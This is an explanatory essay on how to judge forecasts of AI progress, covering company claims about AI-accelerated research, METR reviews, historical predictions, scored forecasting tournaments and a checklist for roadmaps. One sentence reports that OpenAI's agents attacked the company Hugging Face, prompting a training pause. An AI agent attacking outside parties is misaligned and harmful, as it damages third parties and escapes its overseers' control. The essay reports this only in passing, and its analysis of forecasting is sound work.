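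In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private report was less definite, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low.

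The result surprised some experienced forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. He also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year, which would be before OpenAI's date.

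Such an extrapolation assumes that progress on well-specified work will carry over to deciding what to work on. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" that it might soon do so, but this is a prediction by people close to the work, and no published test supports it.

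### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

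The company's position soon became less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). AI's contribution may have grown in the few weeks between the October report and the interview, or the two may have used different standards for what counts as a speed-up.

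| Company | Who assessed it | Effect on overall progress | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | OpenAI | "Meaningfully accelerating", with no overall figure | Set priorities and intervened in over half of successful 4–8-hour tasks |
| Anthropic, October | METR, using Anthropic's data | About twice as fast on well-specified tasks | Led the most important parts of model training |
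| Google DeepMind, October | Google DeepMind | No significant speed-up | Steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes |

The companies' figures for human involvement aren't comparable, since a code change may take minutes and OpenAI's tasks take hours. The accounts also disagree less about speed than they seem to, because METR's lower estimates for Anthropic are close to no acceleration. All three agree that AI does a large share of the coding while people choose the direction. They support OpenAI's claim to have a useful assistant, but they are weak evidence that an automated researcher will follow 18 months later.

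### What would meet the 2028 goal

OpenAI's second goal is a much larger step than its name suggests. Kahn describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Heaven quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, imagining "a whole research lab in a data center". These descriptions differ so widely that almost any result could count as success.

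OpenAI could fix this by publishing a pass mark well before March 2028. A convincing trial would give the system and teams of experienced researchers the same computing budget and six months to work on AI research questions of their own choosing. Outside experts would judge the results without knowing who had produced them, and another laboratory would check whether the most promising methods still worked at a larger scale. The system would pass if its work was at least as good as the human teams' in half of the comparisons.

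The trial would need a fair number of projects. With ten projects, a score of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 76%. With 40, the range narrows to 35–65%.

The rules on human help would matter most. People could stop an experiment for safety reasons, but they couldn't choose the questions, rescue failed runs or pick the best of 100 AI-written proposals. If they picked the proposals, they would supply the judgement that the trial is meant to test. More agent-hours, or another famous proof of a theorem that people had stated, would not meet the goal either.

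A missed deadline would be harder to interpret. In July 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit progress, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI could therefore miss the March 2028 deadline because it chose to wait, so it would need to report what its systems could do separately from what it allowed them to do.

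METR's evaluation-design task could provide an earlier sign. OpenAI's date would look much more credible if METR's staff began using AI-designed evaluations in their own work without having to rework them or sort through hundreds of bad ones.

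## How to test a roadmap's predictions

OpenAI's deadline for an automated researcher is still 15 months away, and many other roadmaps set later dates. Until those dates arrive, readers can compare the forecasts with earlier ones and check the methods behind them. Forecasters have a poor record on dates for human-level AI and a much better one on the next year's benchmark scores.

### Dates for human-level AI since 1950

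*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, that gave a date for human-level AI. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' dates and 27 for non-experts'. The dates showed no sign of converging. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and this was equally common among experts, non-experts and people whose dates had already passed.

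Research on expert judgement finds that experts do well when a task repeats, gives quick feedback and divides into parts. Human-level AI would arrive only once, so nobody forecasting it gets feedback. Armstrong and colleagues therefore expect the best predictions to come from models that divide the problem into parts. The AI 2027 team did this, but still had to guess most of the numbers for the parts.

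A careful plan by well-qualified people can also fail. In 1955 four researchers, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed that ten people spend a summer trying to make machines use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. Armstrong and colleagues judge that this forecast would have seemed the most reliable of its time, yet it was badly wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, correctly predicted in 1965 that the field's optimism would fade. These are two famous cases, so they don't show that outsiders usually do better.

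Armstrong and colleagues also separate "grind", which is work that more people and money will reliably finish, from "insight", which requires an idea that nobody has had yet. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody could say when a proof would come.

Experts were still cautious about such problems in 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report a median forecast of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts took part in that round of the survey, in August and September 2025. AI helped to prove the hypothesis 14 months later. If the 60% had been spread evenly over the period, the chance of success by then would have been

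1 − 0.4^(1.2/15.3) ≈ 7%

One early success doesn't prove that 60% by 2040 was too low, but it came much sooner than the forecast suggested.

### Forecasts that people have scored

Forecasts with shorter deadlines are easier to judge. In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to be settled, out of the tournament's 172. Epoch AI reviewed a later survey, in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. The table gives examples from both, and the forecasts are medians except in the first row.

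| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Forecasters expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance by AI at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 (2022 tournament) | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | It happened | Too little |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 (2022 tournament) | 0.32 million tonnes (superforecasters), 0.60 million (experts) | 0.01 million tonnes | Too much |
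| RE-Bench, research engineering | 1.1 | 1.13 | About the right amount |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | About the right amount |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 88% | 80.9% | Slightly too much |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% | Too little |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% | Too little |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too little |
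| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too much |

In 2022, superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. On four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. The 2025 respondents predicted benchmark results much more accurately, but they had to look only one year ahead. They were also an unusual group, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030.

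The forecasters' largest error was on revenue. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, but correcting it to about $6.4 billion and tripling it still gives only $19 billion. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasters, but it didn't beat extending the trend either. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favours simple rules, and "no change" would have been a terrible forecast for AI benchmarks. Even so, a roadmap's author should show that the roadmap predicts something more accurately than extending the trend in past results would.

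Accurate short-term forecasts are also weak evidence of who is right in the long run. In the tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about risks by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as everyone else. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what those scores mean for real work. The AI 2027 team's fairly accurate predictions for 2025 therefore provide only weak support for its later dates.

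Experienced forecasters have made errors in both directions even on METR's time horizon. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls some reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant eight-hour horizons by August 2025. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but without a large jump. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes expecting too little progress. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was 40 hours. By March she thought this far too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours, though she doubted that METR could measure it. The horizon reported in November, a working week, is near the top of her January range and less than half her March guess.

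### Gaps in the forecasting methods

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews the methods behind AGI forecasts. The most basic gap is that nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, because it has not arrived. Few people build forecasting models, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential ones or test them with other assumptions. The critique of AI 2027 by titotal shows how much such checks can reveal. No data show whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the technology, or to superforecasters, who know forecasting.

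Predicted dates also depend on how the event is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Asking about the same event in different words can move the date by 10 to 15 years.

Sarma and colleagues find the shift towards earlier dates more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and computing models all show it. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. This weakens their first argument, because the three methods may not be independent.

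### Maps of which milestones depend on which

A forecaster who can't yet check the final date can look for early results that bear on it. In "Artificial Canaries" (2021), named after the birds that warned miners of gas, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a way to find such results. Experts list the milestones on the way to a capability, then draw an arrow from one to another wherever the first helps make the second possible. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a "canary", since reaching it would bring many others closer.

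A small map for OpenAI's automated researcher might contain these arrows:

| Milestone | What it would help to make possible |
|---|---|
| Noticing and repairing its own mistakes | Week-long tasks without help, sound experiments, trustworthy notes |
| Telling good research ideas from bad ones | Choosing projects, designing useful evaluations |
| Keeping what it learns from one project to the next | Research programmes that last for months |
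| Proving another famous theorem | None of the above |

On this map, self-correction is the best canary. The map doesn't say how far a result should move the forecast, but Bayes' rule does. Suppose a forecaster gives OpenAI a 30% chance of meeting its 2028 goal. She thinks there is an 80% chance of seeing useful AI-designed evaluations by mid-2027 if OpenAI is going to succeed, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the evaluations appear, her forecast should rise to

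(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

If they don't, it should fall to about 10%. Another famous proof might have a 95% chance of appearing if OpenAI is going to succeed and a 90% chance if it isn't. Seeing one would move her forecast only from 30% to 31%.

Experts can draw the arrows wrongly, however. In a case that matters for most roadmaps, Cotra suggests that month-long software projects may consist largely of shorter jobs that different workers can do. If so, AI systems that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could handle projects of any size. Some systems would manage others and keep records, so no single system would need to learn for months. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Until someone tests this approach, a map can't show whether very long projects depend on continual learning.

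Sarma and colleagues suggest similar warning signs for governments, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise forecasts that put AGI far in the future. Without a map or probabilities, though, officials would still have to decide how much to revise them.

### The Brier score and a poll at METR

Once events have happened, the Brier score measures how good the probabilities were. For N questions, it is

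(1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If an event's true chance is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. Forecasters therefore do best by giving the probability they actually believe.

In late 2025 a METR employee polled colleagues about the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. On average, 12 people gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours, and 10 people gave a 29% chance that it would exceed 32. The poll has three possible results:

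| Longest horizon | Probability implied by the poll | Score on 16 hours | Score on 32 hours | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours or less | 32% | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Between 16 and 32 hours | 39% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| More than 32 hours | 29% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A working week of about 40 hours would be above both thresholds. The staff would then score 0.30, worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

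That score is still conditional, because the poll applied only if METR reported something like its measure at the time, and respondents gave this a probability of only about 60%. METR changed its tasks in January, and Kinniment and colleagues changed them again in November. The 40-hour horizon is also uncertain. If it is too high by a factor of 2.3, the size of error that ErnestScribbler considered for the older suite, the true horizon is 17 hours. Even the 30% correction for noisy task lengths that METR (2026) once suggested would reduce it to 28 hours. Either correction would mean that only the 16-hour threshold was passed, and would improve the staff's score from 0.30 to 0.09.

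The poll would prove little even with an exact figure. Its two questions are linked, because any horizon above 32 hours is also above 16, so one surprise affects both answers. Even if the staff's probabilities had been exactly right, the staff would have had a 61% chance of scoring worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. Distinguishing such forecasters from someone who always says 50% would take around 90 unrelated questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) used 464 questions to compare language models with people.

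Always saying 50% is also a poor baseline here. The longest horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes when the staff answered, and doubling it every seven months gives about 10 hours by the end of 2026. A forecaster who trusted that long-run trend and gave 10% to the first question and 2% to the second would score 0.89 if both events happened. The staff were too cautious, but much less so than that forecaster.

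### Computer chips and adversarial examples

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who worked for a chip maker, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later revised this to every two years. The American semiconductor industry based its technology roadmaps on this trend, so chip makers, suppliers and investors could plan the same steps at the same time. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind unless they kept to the trend.

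The forecast thus helped cause the progress it predicted. It could do so because everyone could measure the target and each company could see what equipment the next step required. Armstrong and colleagues ask whether the trend would have held if history had gone differently, and suggest it may have needed a free market, since Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones.

Adversarial examples are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a neural network give a wrong answer. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes almost invisible to people could make a network label a picture of a school bus as an ostrich. Researchers agreed that the weakness was real, could measure it and published many defences. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine recent defences and defeated six completely and one partly. Training on adversarial examples helps, but 13 years after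 the discovery there is no general solution, because attackers can look for new weaknesses in each defence.

Confident answers to short factual questions look more like the chip problem, since companies can measure their progress and compete on a published score. When work is hard to check, each improved judge gives a model something new to exploit, so poor judgement on that work looks more like adversarial examples.

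A forecast based only on a problem's age ignores sudden changes in the available tools. If the present is equally likely to be any point in a problem's lifetime, a problem that has been open for T years has a t/(T + t) chance of being solved in the next t years. For adversarial examples, that is 13% over two years. For the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, it was 0.6% for 2026, the year of the proof. Two famous cases are also too few to give a reliable base rate. Estimating one would require a list of weaknesses that researchers agreed on years ago, including those that engineers fixed so easily that people forgot them.

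### Six questions to ask of a roadmap

1. Did the author fix a measure before anyone knew the result? A vague target can count as a success whatever happens. Even "week-long tasks" is too vague, since METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* recommends writing forecasts down in advance, as the group did for 2025. But a fixed measure can disappear or become a training target. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, and OpenAI then removed the category. A good roadmap therefore names a backup measure and relies partly on private tests.

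2. Has the remedy worked at any scale? A working example suggests that the remaining task may be grind, which is easier to predict than insight. Small successes can mislead, though. The 1955 proposal could point to simple programs that already worked, and its authors had no way of knowing how much harder ordinary language would be. Results at several sizes are better evidence, because they show whether the benefit grows or shrinks as the system gets larger.

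3. Does the author say which steps depend on which? The same three gaps can take twice as long to close if each has to wait for another. Critics may reply that nobody knows the true order and that a false map could distract planners from another route. That is a real danger, but other people can correct an arrow on a published map, whereas they may never notice an unstated assumption.

4. Is there room for gaps that nobody has listed? In a survey by Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, about a third of the respondents thought that some completely unknown method would be among the main contributors to human-level AI. An allowance for the unknown can, however, protect any date from criticism. It also tends to make forecasts later, although surprises can speed up progress too, as the 2022 forecasters discovered. The allowance should widen the range of dates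 in both directions.

5. Who decides whether a prediction came true? Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the inventor Ray Kurzweil's old predictions. The predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate. Outside judges often have less information than the company, and they may have to accept conditions to get more. When METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, it drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. An arrangement like this is better than self-assessment if the judge discloses it and can refuse to sign.

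6. What does the author gain if people believe the forecast? An early date helps a company to raise money, while a late one protects the reputation of a critic who has long predicted failure. Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that somebody else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, had written the same forecast. If it then seems less convincing, the reader was trusting the author more than the argument. But people with an interest in a technology often know the most about it. Moore's employer made chips, and his forecast held for decades, so an author's interest is a reason to check the evidence more carefully, not to reject the forecast.
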